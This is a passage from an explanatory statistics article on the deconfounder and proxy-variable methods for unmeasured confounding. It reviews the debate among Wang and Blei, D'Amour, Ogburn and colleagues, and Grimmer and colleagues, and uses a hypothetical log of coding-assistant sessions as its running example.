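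D'Amour's explanation is that the same features cannot both measure the confounder and be the treatments under study. Wang and Blei's Theorem 7 avoids this conflict by using different features for each role. For example, the twenty signs could measure difficulty, with the stack trace as the only treatment.

D'Amour finds this use of the theory more interesting than the original one because it might show whether a particular comparison is free of confounding. The analyst assumes that there are no single-cause confounders and looks for a function of the features such that the features are independent of one another conditional on that function. If the analyst finds one and positivity holds within its levels, the comparison can be made within those levels. Otherwise, the analyst stops. In practice, the analyst proceeds when a test detects no dependence, so a weak test will let too many comparisons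 through, and conditional independence is notoriously hard to test.

### The counterexamples

D'Amour assumed that some hidden variable both explains the correlations among the features and removes the confounding. Wang and Blei had argued that any variable that makes the features independent of one another also captures all multi-cause confounding. Elizabeth Ogburn, Ilya Shpitser and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen, who work on the statistics of causal inference, called this premise incorrect in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"* (2019). Unconfoundedness is a relation between the features and the potential outcomes, meaning the outcomes each session would have had under other feature values. Nobody observes all of these outcomes, so any observed data are compatible with unconfoundedness.

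They also objected to pinpointing because a variable computed from the features adds no information about the outcome once we know the features, whereas a confounder normally does. Wang and Blei replied that this holds for every function of the features and doesn't rule out confounding. They said the confounder is "effectively observed" when there are enough features.

The following year, Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen made their objection more concrete in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020). Their first example is abstract, but it translates easily to the coding log. Suppose that each row below describes a quarter of all sessions, and that the task alone determines whether a session fails, so editing the prompt would have no effect on failure.

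| Stack trace | Mention of an earlier attempt | Does the session fail? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

For tasks that are bound to fail, developers include either a trace or a mention of an earlier attempt, but not both. For other tasks, they include both or neither. The type of task therefore affects both features and the outcome, so it is a multi-cause confounder. Yet the features are uncorrelated, because half of the sessions that mention an earlier attempt have a trace, as do half of those that don't.

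In this example, a factor model would find no dependence between the two features to explain. They remain independent of each other given any irrelevant variable, such as a coin flip, so that variable meets the requirement for a substitute confounder. Adjusting for the coin flip changes nothing, and an outcome model that allows for interactions would estimate that adding a stack trace to a bare prompt raises the failure rate from 0 to 100%, when the true effect is zero. The two features together determine the outcome completely, even though each is independent of it when taken alone. Ogburn and colleagues argue that the original proof does not account for this possibility.

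Wang and Blei replied in the March 2020 paper that restated their theory. They argued that the example violates the pinpointing assumption because the coin flip is not a function of the features. They gave the same answer to a second example, which repeats the pattern within each value of Z. They acknowledged that the second example satisfies "no unobserved single-cause confounders" as they had defined it in 2019, but it violates the version they had since adopted from Imai and Jiang.

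The reply is correct, but it doesn't make the first example harmless. If we replace the coin flip with a constant, pinpointing holds trivially, because a constant is a function of anything. The other assumption, that a multi-cause separator removes all the confounding, then fails. An analyst would see no sign of this failure in the recorded features.

In an April 2020 update, Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the two restated assumptions are enough for a factor model to control confounding, and called the claim "unsurprising and uncontroversial". But they argued that the new assumptions undermine the 2019 theorems. Theorems 6 and 7 use the expected outcome given both the features and the confounder, E[Y | A = a, Z = z]. If Z is a function f of the features, this expression has no meaning unless z = f(a). They compare it to asking for the average outcome when A = 1 and A² = 10. A parametric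 model can extrapolate to a combination that is missing from the data, but not to one that is logically impossible.

Wang and Blei had already said that the failure of positivity is separate from unconfoundedness and is why their theorems need further conditions. Researchers still disagree about whether the theorems hold under those conditions.

The two sides also disagree about why such methods sometimes work. Ogburn and colleagues accept that the methods can succeed in genetics, where ancestry gives every gene and the trait a common structure. In their view, independence among the features results from capturing that structure and does not by itself remove confounding. Wang and Blei maintain that the independence requirement matters because it specifies which confounders the method targets and excludes variables that several features cause.

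Researchers agree more about what the features alone can establish. Wang and Blei accept that their method rests on assumptions nobody can check. In their later work on causal graphs, *Multiple Causes* (2019), they identify the effects by assuming that some function of the features has no effect on the outcome. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (Saha, Bates and Shah, 2026) still describes the deconfounder's identification results as debated, and offers a new result with different assumptions.

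### What a parametric assumption adds

That new result is possible because D'Amour's theorem applies only when the outcome model can take any form. Saha and colleagues require the average outcome at confounder value u to have the form γ_uᵀξ(a), where ξ(a) is a known list of functions of the features, such as a constant and the features themselves. The coefficients γ_u can differ between confounder values, so the features can have different effects on hard and easy tasks. Saha and colleagues also assume that the confounder has a finite number of values, that at least three features are independent of one another given the confounder, and that the distributions of each feature at the different confounder values are linearly independent.

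The average outcome among sessions with features a is then

E[Y | a] = Σ_u P(U=u | a) γ_uᵀξ(a)

The features determine the probabilities P(U=u | a), which the analyst estimates by tensor decomposition. An ordinary regression of the outcome on the products of these probabilities and ξ(a) then gives the coefficients, as long as no product is redundant. The answer is unique because the same few coefficients have to account for the failure rates at all combinations of features, whereas in the binary example each combination had its own unknown h and e.

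The data can partly test such a model, but not the part that determines the answer. In the earlier log with twenty signs of difficulty, half of hard sessions and a tenth of easy ones fail, and the signs themselves have no effect on failure. About 12% of sessions with nine signs fail, 26% with ten and 47% with eleven. The rate is close to 10% below nine signs and close to 50% above eleven.

An analyst who assumes that the signs have linear, additive effects can explain this curve only by hidden difficulty, and will correctly conclude that the signs are harmless. But the data would be exactly the same if difficulty didn't matter and the signs themselves caused failures, with little effect until there were about nine of them and a steep rise after that. In that case, removing three signs from a prompt with eleven would cut its failure rate from 47% to 10%, whereas under the first explanation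 the rate wouldn't change.

The analyst could have rejected the first model if the failure rates had not followed the predicted curve. When they do follow it, no amount of data can distinguish the first model from the second. Most people would reasonably find hidden difficulty more plausible than a sudden threshold at about ten signs, but that judgement comes from knowledge of developers and models, not from the log. D'Amour therefore argues that anyone who relies on a parametric model for identification must believe that it is true of the world, not just that it describes the observed data acceptably.

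Flexible models are no more reliable when the data don't determine the effect. In one of D'Amour's simulations, a weak penalty on a single parameter could move the estimate to any point in the ignorance region (the set of effects consistent with the observed data).

Standard measures of uncertainty don't reveal the problem either. As the log grows, a Bayesian analysis will put almost all its probability on one answer if it assumes linear effects and on another if it assumes a threshold. The Heckman selection model, which economists use when data are missing for reasons related to the outcome, is similarly sensitive to its assumptions. D'Amour cites studies whose conclusions changed starkly when analysts replaced the model's usual normal distribution for the hidden variables with one that allows more extreme values.

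## Does the deconfounder do better than ordinary regression?

The deconfounder might estimate the effects more accurately than a naive regression even when the data can't determine them. A naive regression relates the outcome to all the features and ignores hidden confounders. Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020) compared the two methods in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models to adjust for multiple cause confounding*, using proofs and reruns of the published studies.

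They start from a point that Ogburn and colleagues had also made, that the substitute confounder Ẑ adds no information once we know the features:

E[Y | A, Ẑ] = E[Y | A]

The deconfounder computes its substitute confounder from the features, so a regression flexible enough to fit any function of those features can already fit whatever the substitute would contribute. The substitute can help only by steering the regression towards a particular function.

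### How the error changes with the number of features

In the linear model from the previous sections, Grimmer and colleagues derive the error that remains in the naive regression's coefficients even with unlimited data:

(θᵀθ + σ²I)⁻¹ θᵀγ

Here θ holds the loadings (how strongly each confounder, scaled to variance 1, affects each feature), σ² is the variance of the features' independent noise, and γ is the confounders' effect on the outcome.

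Suppose the only confounder is task difficulty, with effect g on the outcome, and each of m features equals difficulty plus independent noise of variance 1, so all the loadings are 1. The formula then gives an error of g/(m+1) for every feature. This is because the best guess of a task's difficulty is the sum of its features divided by m+1, and the error in each feature's coefficient is g times the feature's weight in that guess. The error for a larger change is the sum of the errors for its parts.

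| Change to the features | Error with 10 features | Error with 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one by one unit | g/11 = 0.09g | g/101 = 0.01g |
| Raise one and lower another | 0 | 0 |
| Raise half of them | 5g/11 = 0.45g | 50g/101 = 0.50g |
| Raise all of them | 10g/11 = 0.91g | 100g/101 = 0.99g |

Adding features therefore helps answer questions about one feature or a small fixed number of them, such as whether developers should write longer prompts, but not questions about what would happen if a company replaced its whole prompt template. The error for changing all the features together is mg/(m+1), which approaches g as m grows. In the log, all the features rise together mostly because the task is harder, so the regression attributes nearly the whole effect of difficulty to the template.

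Even for one feature, the improvement may be smaller than it looks. If the true effects of the m features add up to a fixed total T, the average effect is T/m. The error is then about g/T of the average effect, however many features there are.

The error for a single feature vanishes only if, for each confounder, the sum of the squared loadings grows without limit as features are added. Grimmer and colleagues call this condition strong infinite confounding. In the example this sum is m, so the condition holds. If the loadings shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the sum stays below 1.09, and the error for the first feature never falls below 0.48g. The condition also fails in D'Amour's example with shrinking loadings, where the sum stays at 1 as features are added.

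Pinpointing requires the same condition, so it is much more demanding than it first appeared. Wang and Blei had excluded confounders that affect only one feature, but a confounder that affects only three features, or thirty, also leaves an error that adding more features can't remove.

### What the substitute changes

In the linear model, a regression on both the features and the substitute has no unique solution. The deconfounder papers avoid this problem in several ways, and Grimmer and colleagues work out the error of each.

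Some analyses draw random values of the substitute confounder from its estimated distribution instead of using its mean. The software can then produce an answer, but with unlimited data its error equals that of the naive regression.

Other versions of the deconfounder penalise large coefficients. In the example, this changes the error for each feature from g/(m+1) to (g − b)/(m+2), where b is the average of the features' true effects. With ten features (m = 10) and g = 1, the naive error is 0.09. The penalised deconfounder's error is zero if b is 1, but 0.17 if b is −1. The penalty pulls the estimates towards zero, which offsets the confounding when b is 1 but adds to it when b is −1. The analyst can't tell which case applies without already knowing the effects.

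A third approach, common in genetics and based on Wang and Blei's Theorem 7, keeps the substitute but drops most of the features from the outcome regression. This can produce large errors. In the example, holding the substitute fixed also fixes the sum of the features, so a session with more of one feature must have less of the others. The estimate therefore mixes that feature's effect with the effects of the others, and the size of the error is the average effect of the features left out. In a simulation where every feature had a true effect of 10, the average error was 10.000 with both three and 200 features. The naive regression's error fell from 0.333 with three features to 0.011 with 200, close to the 0.010 of a regression that included the true confounder.

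This approach worked in the stack-trace example because the twenty signs of difficulty had no effects of their own. It also works if the omitted effects average out to zero in the right way or shrink quickly enough as features are added. But those are assumptions about the effects the analyst is trying to estimate.

Two theorems extend the comparison beyond the linear model. Theorem 1 assumes that the features determine the confounder in the limit of many features, and that each feature's effect doesn't depend on the confounder or the other features. Any deconfounder that converges to the true effects then gives the same answer as a flexible naive regression, for any finite set of features. This regression uses the remaining features to predict the features of interest and the outcome, then relates the two sets of prediction errors. With enough remaining features, the predictions capture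 the confounder's influence. Grimmer and colleagues warn that the regression needs a lot of data because it has to learn that influence without a factor model.

Theorem 2 covers features with continuous distributions and any outcome model that adds the contributions of the confounder and the features. With a finite number of features, the deconfounder does not converge to the true effects, even with unlimited data. The features are noisy measurements of the confounder, so the substitute confounder never captures it fully. The part it misses still affects the outcome and is still related to the features. So the assumptions that make the deconfounder correct also make a flexible naive regression correct, and no real log satisfies them exactly.

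### Rerunning the simulations

These results apply to unlimited data, and a method can still be useful in smaller samples. Grimmer and colleagues therefore reran all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers, using more stable estimation methods and a wider range of settings.

One design, from a 2019 study of a medical version of the deconfounder, simulates 1,000 patients, two drugs and one hidden confounder. Grimmer and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets from this design, whereas the original study reported only one. They also wrote a simpler version of the deconfounder, which extracts one common factor and then runs a ridge regression. The table gives the root mean squared error of each drug's estimated effect.

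| True effects of drugs 1 and 2 | Method | Error, drug 1 | Error, drug 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.3 | Naive regression | 0.125 | 0.164 |
| 0 and 0.3 | Regression with the true confounder | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 0 and 0.3 | Original deconfounder | 0.690 | 0.897 |
| 0 and 0.3 | Simpler deconfounder | 0.031 | 0.149 |
| −0.3 and 0.3 | Original deconfounder | 0.701 | 0.914 |
| −0.3 and 0.3 | Simpler deconfounder | 0.191 | 0.106 |

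The original deconfounder did far worse than the naive regression because the substitute confounder was nearly a copy of the two drugs combined, which made the estimates vary widely between datasets. The simpler version was very accurate for drug 1 only because that drug's true effect was zero and the ridge penalty pulls estimates towards zero. When the true effect was −0.3, the error for drug 1 rose sixfold. This made the simpler version slightly worse overall than the naive regression, whose bias does not depend on the true effects.

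The example also shows that the predictive check cannot always tell us whether the deconfounder will do better than naive regression. The two versions of the simulation differ only in drug 1's effect on the outcome. The check uses only the drugs, whose distribution is identical in both versions, so it must give the same result in both, even though the deconfounder does better than naive regression in one and worse in the other. In a separate simulation designed to test the check, Grimmer and colleagues found that it did not reliably indicate whether the deconfounder would perform well, either in absolute terms or relative to naive regression.

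The deconfounder did better than ordinary regression in a design from Wang's online tutorial, where the outcome depends on the squares of two features and of the confounder. The square of the substitute confounder contains the product of the two features, which a regression on their squares alone leaves out. But an analyst who knows enough to square the substitute could add that product to the regression directly. Grimmer and colleagues did so, and their regression matched the deconfounder when the variables were positively correlated and clearly beat it when the correlation was negative.

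They put the largest improvement that Wang and Blei reported for the genome simulations at 3%. That seems too low, since the fall in error described earlier, from 49.66 to 41.05, is 17%. In their own replication, however, the deconfounder did worse than naive regression on the variants that affected the trait, which are the ones geneticists want to find.

### Stan Lee's cameos

Wang and Blei had judged their film analysis partly by how well it predicted the revenue of unusual films. Grimmer and colleagues looked at its estimates of individual actors' effects. The outcome is the logarithm of revenue, so exponentiating an actor's coefficient gives the estimated factor by which that actor multiplies a film's revenue.

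Stan Lee, the comic-book writer, had the largest estimated effect of any actor. He appears for about 200 seconds in total, in films based mainly on his Marvel comics. According to the deconfounder, his presence multiplied a film's revenue by 9.29, which amounts to 15.5 billion dollars over all his films. The naive regression gave a factor of 9.31, so the adjustment barely changed the estimate, even though the method is supposed to find hidden variables such as whether a film is a Marvel film.

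The estimates were also unstable. When Grimmer and colleagues refitted the same kind of factor model to the same cast lists, Courteney Cox came first with a factor of 15.32 and Tom Cruise second with 14.74. In the version that handles one actor at a time, Jess Harnell came first with 13.49. He voices characters in the expensive *Transformers* films, and most of his other work is not in the data.

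They then ran an ordinary regression that adjusted for each film's budget, and Lee dropped out of the top five. Sacha Baron Cohen now had the largest factor, 6.93, and nobody else's exceeded 4.08. Grimmer and colleagues consider these figures much more reasonable, though probably still too high. Budget is a textbook multi-cause confounder, because a large budget lets a studio hire many well-known actors and reflects its belief that the film will sell. The deconfounder should have captured budget from the cast lists but evidently did not.

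Nobody knows the actors' true effects, and budget is an imperfect control. Hiring an expensive star raises the budget, so adjusting for budget may remove part of the star's real effect. This objection is weak for a cameo of a few seconds. After Wang and Blei saw a draft of the critique in July 2020, a version of their code that adjusts for budget and running time appeared online.

Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2023) repeat the 15.5 billion dollar figure in the version published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, but they summarise the replications more evenly. In the 2020 abstract they reported that the deconfounder did not consistently outperform naive regression, while in the published one they report that neither method consistently outperforms the other. They still conclude that neither can replace careful research design.

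### When a substitute can still help

A factor model may still save data or computing time. In *Substitute Adjustment via Recovery of Latent Variables*, Adams and Hansen (2025) agree that the method is in effect a regression with the added assumption that the other features matter only through the substitute. But they name two advantages that Grimmer and colleagues had not highlighted.

One advantage is that an analyst can fit the factor model without any outcomes. This could matter for usage logs, where a company may have features for millions of sessions but reliable judgements of success for only a few thousand. The company could learn to recognise hard tasks from all the sessions and use the judged ones only to relate difficulty to failure. The other advantage is that, with millions of features, many small regressions run much faster than one huge one.

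Adams and Hansen tested the idea on simulated data with ten hidden groups and up to 1,000 observations. The outcome depended on the hidden group and on 1,000 features, of which the analyst saw 125 or 175. The method eventually put about 7% of observations in the wrong group with 125 features and about 2% with 175. When the groups affected the outcome, the three most accurate estimators all used the substitute. They beat double machine learning, which used boosted decision trees to make the same two predictions as the flexible naive regression above.

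The simulated data matched the method's assumptions, and Adams and Hansen acknowledge that a more complicated hidden variable or extra dependence among the features could ruin its performance. They also restrict the method to one feature at a time and call estimating the effect of changing all the features together "too ambitious". The mg/(m+1) error in the example supports that view.

### Newer versions

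Recent versions of the deconfounder add structure to the factor model or narrow the question, and Raykov and colleagues do both. Their shrinkage priors pull weak loadings towards zero, more strongly with each additional factor. The priors are meant to leave a few factors that each affect at least two features, with no single feature dominating. This also guards against a substitute confounder that merely copies one recorded feature.

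Raykov and colleagues ask a narrower question, about the effects of changes at right angles to the confounder's direction. In the example with equal loadings, these changes sum to zero, and the naive regression already gets their effects exactly right, even with two features. To interpret the restricted answer as the full effect of an intervention, they must assume that moving the features along the confounder's direction has no effect on the outcome.

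They also prove that the full effects can be estimated consistently if adjusting for the hidden variable removes all confounding, positivity holds given that variable, and the substitute converges to it. They say that a model of the features cannot establish the first condition. In data from an Alzheimer's study, their substitutes reproduced much of the adjustment obtained by using spinal-fluid biomarkers directly. This is encouraging evidence that the substitute can track a real hidden variable, but it doesn't show that adjusting for the biomarkers gives the correct effects.

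*Spatial Deconfounder* (Khot, Oprescu and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) adapts the method to geographical data in which each location has only one treatment, such as whether its air pollution exceeds a guideline. To get many features, it adds the pollution levels of neighbouring areas, which also affect local health. Weather influences all of these features, and a neural network infers a substitute for such shared causes from the local pattern of pollution, using a prior that favours values varying smoothly across the map. A second model then estimates the effects.

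Khot and colleagues claim nonparametric identification under weak assumptions, but their theorem has demanding conditions. Every confounder that affects only a single location must be recorded. A function of the observed treatments and covariates must remove the remaining confounding, and the neural network must converge to that function. The theorem also requires the separable outcome and the step-function substitute confounder of Wang and Blei's Theorem 6. D'Amour objects that many substitute confounders may fit the same data. Khot and colleagues say they do not avoid this problem in general, but argue that smoothness and shared geography make recovery more plausible, "though not guaranteed".

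They tested the method on real environmental data with simulated outcomes, hiding an important covariate each time. The substitute is best judged by comparing the same outcome network with and without it. In a test on sulphate and fine-particle pollution with organic carbon hidden, the error in the direct effect was 0.06 standard deviations of the outcome with the substitute and 0.07 without. For the effect of neighbouring areas, the error was 0.07 with the substitute and 0.05 without. Both differences are within the reported uncertainty. In a test on pollution and mortality, the substitute reduced the error in the direct effect from 0.06 to 0.04.

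The predictive check again did not reliably indicate the size of the error. In another sulphate test, with ammonium hidden, the factor model scored 0.51 on the check, which is nearly ideal. The estimated direct effect was off by only 0.02, but the estimated effect of neighbouring areas was off by 0.32, which was still the best result of any method tested. When Khot and colleagues added hidden confounders that each affected a single location, the method's errors grew and methods without a substitute confounder became competitive.

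## What extra information makes the effects identifiable?

The deconfounder and its successors use only the features and the outcome. D'Amour proposed also recording suitable proxy variables, which carry information about the hidden confounder and lack certain direct links to the features or the outcome. His impossibility theorem no longer applies when the log contains such proxies.

Even one proxy can reveal confounding. Suppose a project manager labels some tickets "complex" before anyone starts work, and developers never see the labels. In the coding assistant's log, 65% of sessions with a stack trace concern a labelled ticket, compared with 30% of other sessions. Pasting a trace can't change an earlier label, so something else must link the two.

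Epidemiologists call such a variable a negative control outcome. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to experiments in which language models simulate users. They asked each simulated user about stable traits, such as race, after one of two interventions. If the answers differ between the two groups, the model is simulating different kinds of people in each. They warn that a control only weakly related to the hidden attributes can make the bias look smaller than it is.

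Removing the confounding is harder. Adjusting for the label as if it were difficulty itself removes only about a quarter of the bias in this example. The trace has no effect here, so the whole raw gap of 23 points in failure rates is bias. Adjustment reduces it to 17 points (36% with a trace and 19% without). *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (2025) also found biased estimates in simulations that treated proxies as confounders.

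### Recovering an effect from two proxies

Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, showed that two proxies of different kinds can remove the bias completely. The outcome-side proxy, W, may affect the outcome, but at any given value of the confounder it must be unrelated to the features and to the other proxy. The feature-side proxy, V, may be directly linked to the features, but once we know the features and the confounder it must tell us nothing more about the outcome:

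W ⊥ (A, V) | U and V ⊥ Y | (A, U)

Here ⊥ means "is independent of". *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) notes that either proxy may be a cause of the confounder rather than an effect of it, and that the treatment may affect V.

In the log, the manager's label can be W, and V can be whether the developer has already had a session about the same bug. We assume that an earlier session may prompt the developer to paste a trace but does not directly affect whether the present session fails.

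| Sessions | Number | Labelled complex | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, earlier session | 200 | 74% | 46% |
| Trace, no earlier session | 200 | 56% | 34% |
| No trace, earlier session | 200 | 35% | 20% |
| No trace, no earlier session | 400 | 27.5% | 15% |
| All sessions | 1,000 | 44% | 26% |

The company can compute all of these numbers without knowing which tasks are hard. The first two rows both have traces, so their failure rates differ only because their mixes of hard and easy tasks differ. The second row's label rate is 18 points lower than the first's, and its failure rate is 12 points lower. Across all sessions the label rate is 44%, another 12 points below the second row. With that mix of tasks, the failure rate would be lower in the same proportion, by 8 points, at 26%.

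In sessions without a trace, failures rise by 5 points when labels rise by 7.5. At that rate, a further 9-point rise in labels, to 44%, corresponds to a 6-point rise in failures, which again gives a failure rate of 26%. The estimated effect of the trace is therefore zero, which is correct.

It works because, among sessions with the same features, the label rate and the failure rate both change in a straight line with the share of hard tasks. The analyst can therefore relate one to the other without learning that share, or even how accurate the labels are. For any number of categories, the formula is

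P(y | do(a)) = P(y | V, a) P(W | V, a)⁻¹ P(W)

The first factor is a row of failure rates, one for each value of V. The second is the inverse of a matrix whose columns give the distribution of W at each value of V, and the third is the overall distribution of W. For sessions with a trace, the matrix has rows (0.74, 0.56) and (0.26, 0.44). Multiplying its inverse by the overall distribution (0.44, 0.56) gives weights of −2/3 and 5/3. Applying these weights to the failure rates, 0.46 and 0.34, gives −2/3 × 0.46 + 5/3 × 0.34 = 0.26.

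The independence conditions explain why the hidden variable drops out. They imply that

P(W | V, a) = P(W | U) P(U | V, a)

P(y | V, a) = P(y | U, a) P(U | V, a)

Multiplying the second expression by the inverse of the first cancels P(U | V, a) and leaves P(y | U, a) P(W | U)⁻¹. Since P(W) = P(W | U) P(U), multiplying by P(W) then cancels P(W | U) and leaves P(y | U, a) P(U), the adjustment formula with difficulty included.

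### When the proxies carry too little information

The matrix has an inverse only if the label rate differs between sessions with and without an earlier session. Otherwise the two groups would give one point instead of a line, and we couldn't extrapolate.

The proxies also need at least as many categories as the confounder. Suppose managers label 20% of easy tasks, 50% of medium tasks and 80% of hard tasks. A yes-or-no label can't distinguish a group of medium tasks from a group split evenly between easy and hard, because both would have a label rate of 50%, though they might fail at very different rates.

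The general requirement, called completeness, is that among units with the same features, the only function of the confounder that averages to zero at every value of V is zero itself. This means that if a function of the confounder varies among those units, its average must change with V. When the variables are categorical, an analyst who knows how many categories the confounder has can check completeness from the matrix. When they are continuous and the model is unrestricted, nobody can test it.

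Continuous variables also turn the matrix equation into an integral equation. The analyst looks for a "bridge function" h that satisfies

P(y | v, a) = ∫ h(w, a, y) f(w | v, a) dw

and then averages h over the distribution of W. Small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in h. Even the small example is fragile. If eight fewer of the 200 sessions in the third row had the label, well within ordinary chance, the estimated failure rate without a trace would rise from 26% to 37%. The same extrapolation can magnify any confounding that the proxies miss.

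D'Amour showed both the benefit and the drawback by adding two proxies to the simulation in which a weak penalty had determined the estimate. The simulation had 15,000 data points and six yes-or-no features, and the goal was to estimate how often the outcome would occur if the first five features were present and the sixth absent. With the proxies, the penalty hardly affected the estimates, but the estimates still varied widely over 20 simulations. This variation is ordinary sampling error, which more data would reduce.

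*ProximalFM* (Muller, Kharel and colleagues, 2026) is a recent attempt to stabilise such estimates. Muller and colleagues trained a transformer on synthetic datasets designed to contain valid proxies. Given a new dataset, the transformer returns a probability distribution over the effect without solving the integral equation. Its advantage over other methods was largest when confounding was strong and the proxies were weak. But a Bayesian estimate also depends most on its prior when the proxies are weak, and the prior here is the choice of synthetic datasets. Muller and colleagues couldn't guarantee completeness even in those datasets, so as a rule of thumb they gave the proxies more dimensions than the confounder.

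Testing whether a feature has any effect takes less information than measuring the effect. In the table, all four groups lie on one line, with the failure rate 3.3 points below two-thirds of the label rate. If the trace affected failure, the groups with a trace would generally lie on a different line from those without. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen turn this comparison into a formal test, which can work even when V has fewer categories than the confounder.

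### A variable that affects only the features

Ordinary proxy methods don't use the correlations among features, which the deconfounder starts from. Miao, Hu and colleagues combine proxies with these correlations. Their first method needs a feature-side proxy, which they call an auxiliary variable, but replaces the outcome-side proxy with a factor model.

Recall the combination of features for which half the sessions are hard and 40% fail, so that 0.5h + 0.5e = 0.4. Suppose the company installs a plug-in that pastes stack traces automatically, on half its machines, chosen at random. A trace is weaker evidence of a hard task if software pasted it. Among sessions with this combination, the factor model might therefore put the share of hard tasks at 40% with the plug-in and 60% without. If 36% and 44% of these sessions fail, we have two equations:

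0.4h + 0.6e = 0.36

0.6h + 0.4e = 0.44

Their only solution is h = 0.6 and e = 0.2. Since 30% of all tasks are hard, the intervention would give a failure rate of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. Without the plug-in, this rate could have been anything from 0.24 to 0.56.

The outcome model can take any form, and the analyst never has to decide whether a particular session was hard. This avoids the failure of positivity that occurs when the confounder is pinpointed. But the features must determine the factor model, apart from harmless changes such as swapping the labels "hard" and "easy". In a linear factor model, each confounder must affect at least three features, which is stricter than Wang and Blei's assumption of no single-cause confounders.

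The linear case also shows how one auxiliary variable can correct many effects. Suppose there are nine features, each equal to difficulty plus independent noise of variance 1, and difficulty has an effect of 1 on the outcome. By the earlier formula, the naive regression's error is 1/10 for every feature. Now suppose the plug-in raises one feature by one unit. A regression on the features and the plug-in gives the plug-in a coefficient of −0.1, because among sessions with identical features, those with the plug-in tend to have easier tasks.

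The plug-in has no effect of its own on the outcome, so this coefficient can only come from confounding. The analyst uses the factor model to convert it into an error of 0.1 for each of the nine features, then subtracts that error from each estimate. Conventional instrumental-variable methods also use variables that affect the outcome only through the features, but they would need nine of them.

If the plug-in also sent other diagnostic information to the assistant, the correction would be wrong. In one of Miao, Hu and colleagues' simulations, six auxiliary variables had direct effects of 0.2 or 0.3 on the outcome, compared with 1 for each feature. Every method then gave biased estimates for the confounded features, and none was consistently better than the others.

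### Assuming that most features have no effect

Their second route needs no additional variable. Suppose the naive regression on the same nine features gives these coefficients:

0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0

If most features have no effect, the repeated value of 0.1 must be the error from confounding. Subtracting it from each estimate leaves six effects of zero and three of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. The feature that lowers the outcome by 0.1 appeared to have no effect in the naive regression.

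When features depend on the confounder to different degrees, their errors differ too, but the factor model gives the ratios between them. The analyst then uses a regression that tolerates outliers to find the strength of confounding that explains most of the coefficients. With |C| confounded features and q confounders, this works only if at most (|C| − q)/2 of those features affect the outcome. Here the limit is four of nine, and the analyst doesn't need to know which features they are.

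The same reasoning gives a test of whether any of the features has an effect, without assuming that most have none. If none had an effect, all nine coefficients would be equal, so the three exceptions are evidence that at least one does. But nine coefficients of 0.1 could come from confounding alone, or from nine real effects of 0.1 with no confounding, so equal coefficients wouldn't show that the features have no effect.

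In a simulation where four of seven confounded features had effects, more than the method allows, its bias was sometimes larger than the naive regression's. *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies* (2025) relaxes the majority assumption by using several outcomes, which for a coding assistant might include failed tests, discarded code and poor ratings. Each feature may affect some of these outcomes, and each outcome may respond to some of the features.

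Miao, Hu and colleagues applied both routes to data on 227 mice to find which of 17 genes affect body weight through their activity. They used five genetic variants as auxiliary variables and assumed one hidden confounder. The same four genes had significant effects under both routes and the naive regression. The auxiliary route added four more, and the other route suggested one more.

A statistical test then rejected the one-factor model. With two factors, four genes remained significant by the auxiliary route and two by the other. With three factors, none did, so three or more hidden confounders could explain all the associations. The loss of significance may also reflect imprecise estimates, since there were only 227 mice. The majority assumption is also hard to defend here, because earlier researchers had selected these 17 genes as likely to affect weight.

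### Features as proxies for one another

D'Amour noted that the features can serve as one kind of proxy. Under the factor model, they are independent of one another given the confounder, so any feature can be an outcome-side proxy for the others. The feature-side proxy is harder to find because it must have no effect on the outcome. He suggested that a large and varied set of features might include some loosely related ones that qualify.

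In *Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei turned this into an identification theorem. They divide the features into three groups: C, whose effects the analyst wants; X, which serves as the outcome-side proxy; and N. Some function f of the features in N must satisfy

f(A_N) ⊥ Y | (U, A_C, A_X)

so that f(A_N) can be the feature-side proxy. Both proxies must also satisfy completeness conditions. The theorem never covers all the features at once, because some have to act as proxies, and so it doesn't contradict D'Amour's. If two features have no effect on the outcome, it can identify the effect of each feature separately.

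Wang and Blei argue that the condition can hold even when every feature matters. In their example, bread and butter bring joy only when served together, and f records whether exactly one of them is served. But f carries information about joy, because meals with exactly one never bring joy, while the other meals include those with both, which do.

In their more serious example, the risk of a heart attack depends on the ratio of two types of cholesterol, and they propose the product of the two as f. The product must be absent from the formula for risk and must also be statistically unrelated to the ratio among people with the same value of the confounder.

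They say the analyst needs to know only that a suitable function exists. They prove that the deconfounder then gives correct answers if its fitted model also contains such a function. This is a substantial condition, as the nine coefficients show. Suppose the analyst wrongly assumes that the feature with a coefficient of 0.4 has no effect. The error from confounding would then appear to be 0.4, and six features with no effect would appear to have effects of −0.3. If the outcome is noisy enough, this incorrect model fits the data as well as the true one. Miao, Hu and colleagues exclude it by assuming that most features have no effect.

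### Identification from the shape of a curve

Instead of recording more variables, an analyst can assume more about the outcome. Kong, Yang and Wang (2019), in *Identifiability of causal effects with multiple causes and a binary outcome*, study a yes-or-no outcome with one normally distributed confounder and features that depend on it linearly. In their model, a session fails when a random threshold T is no greater than a score:

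Y = 1 if T ≤ α + βᵀA + γU, and 0 otherwise

Among sessions with the same features, difficulty is still normally distributed, and this variation stretches out the curve that relates the features to the failure rate. If T has a logistic distribution, as in logistic regression, the curve becomes a mixture of logistic and normal shapes, and its exact form is enough to determine how much of the variation comes from difficulty. If T is normal, as in probit regression, the added variation only produces another normal curve, so γ remains unknown.

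Kong and colleagues prove that the effects are identified if and only if T is neither normal nor constant. At least three features must depend on the confounder, and for at least one of them the analyst must know whether the confounding is positive or negative. The result doesn't generally extend to several confounders.

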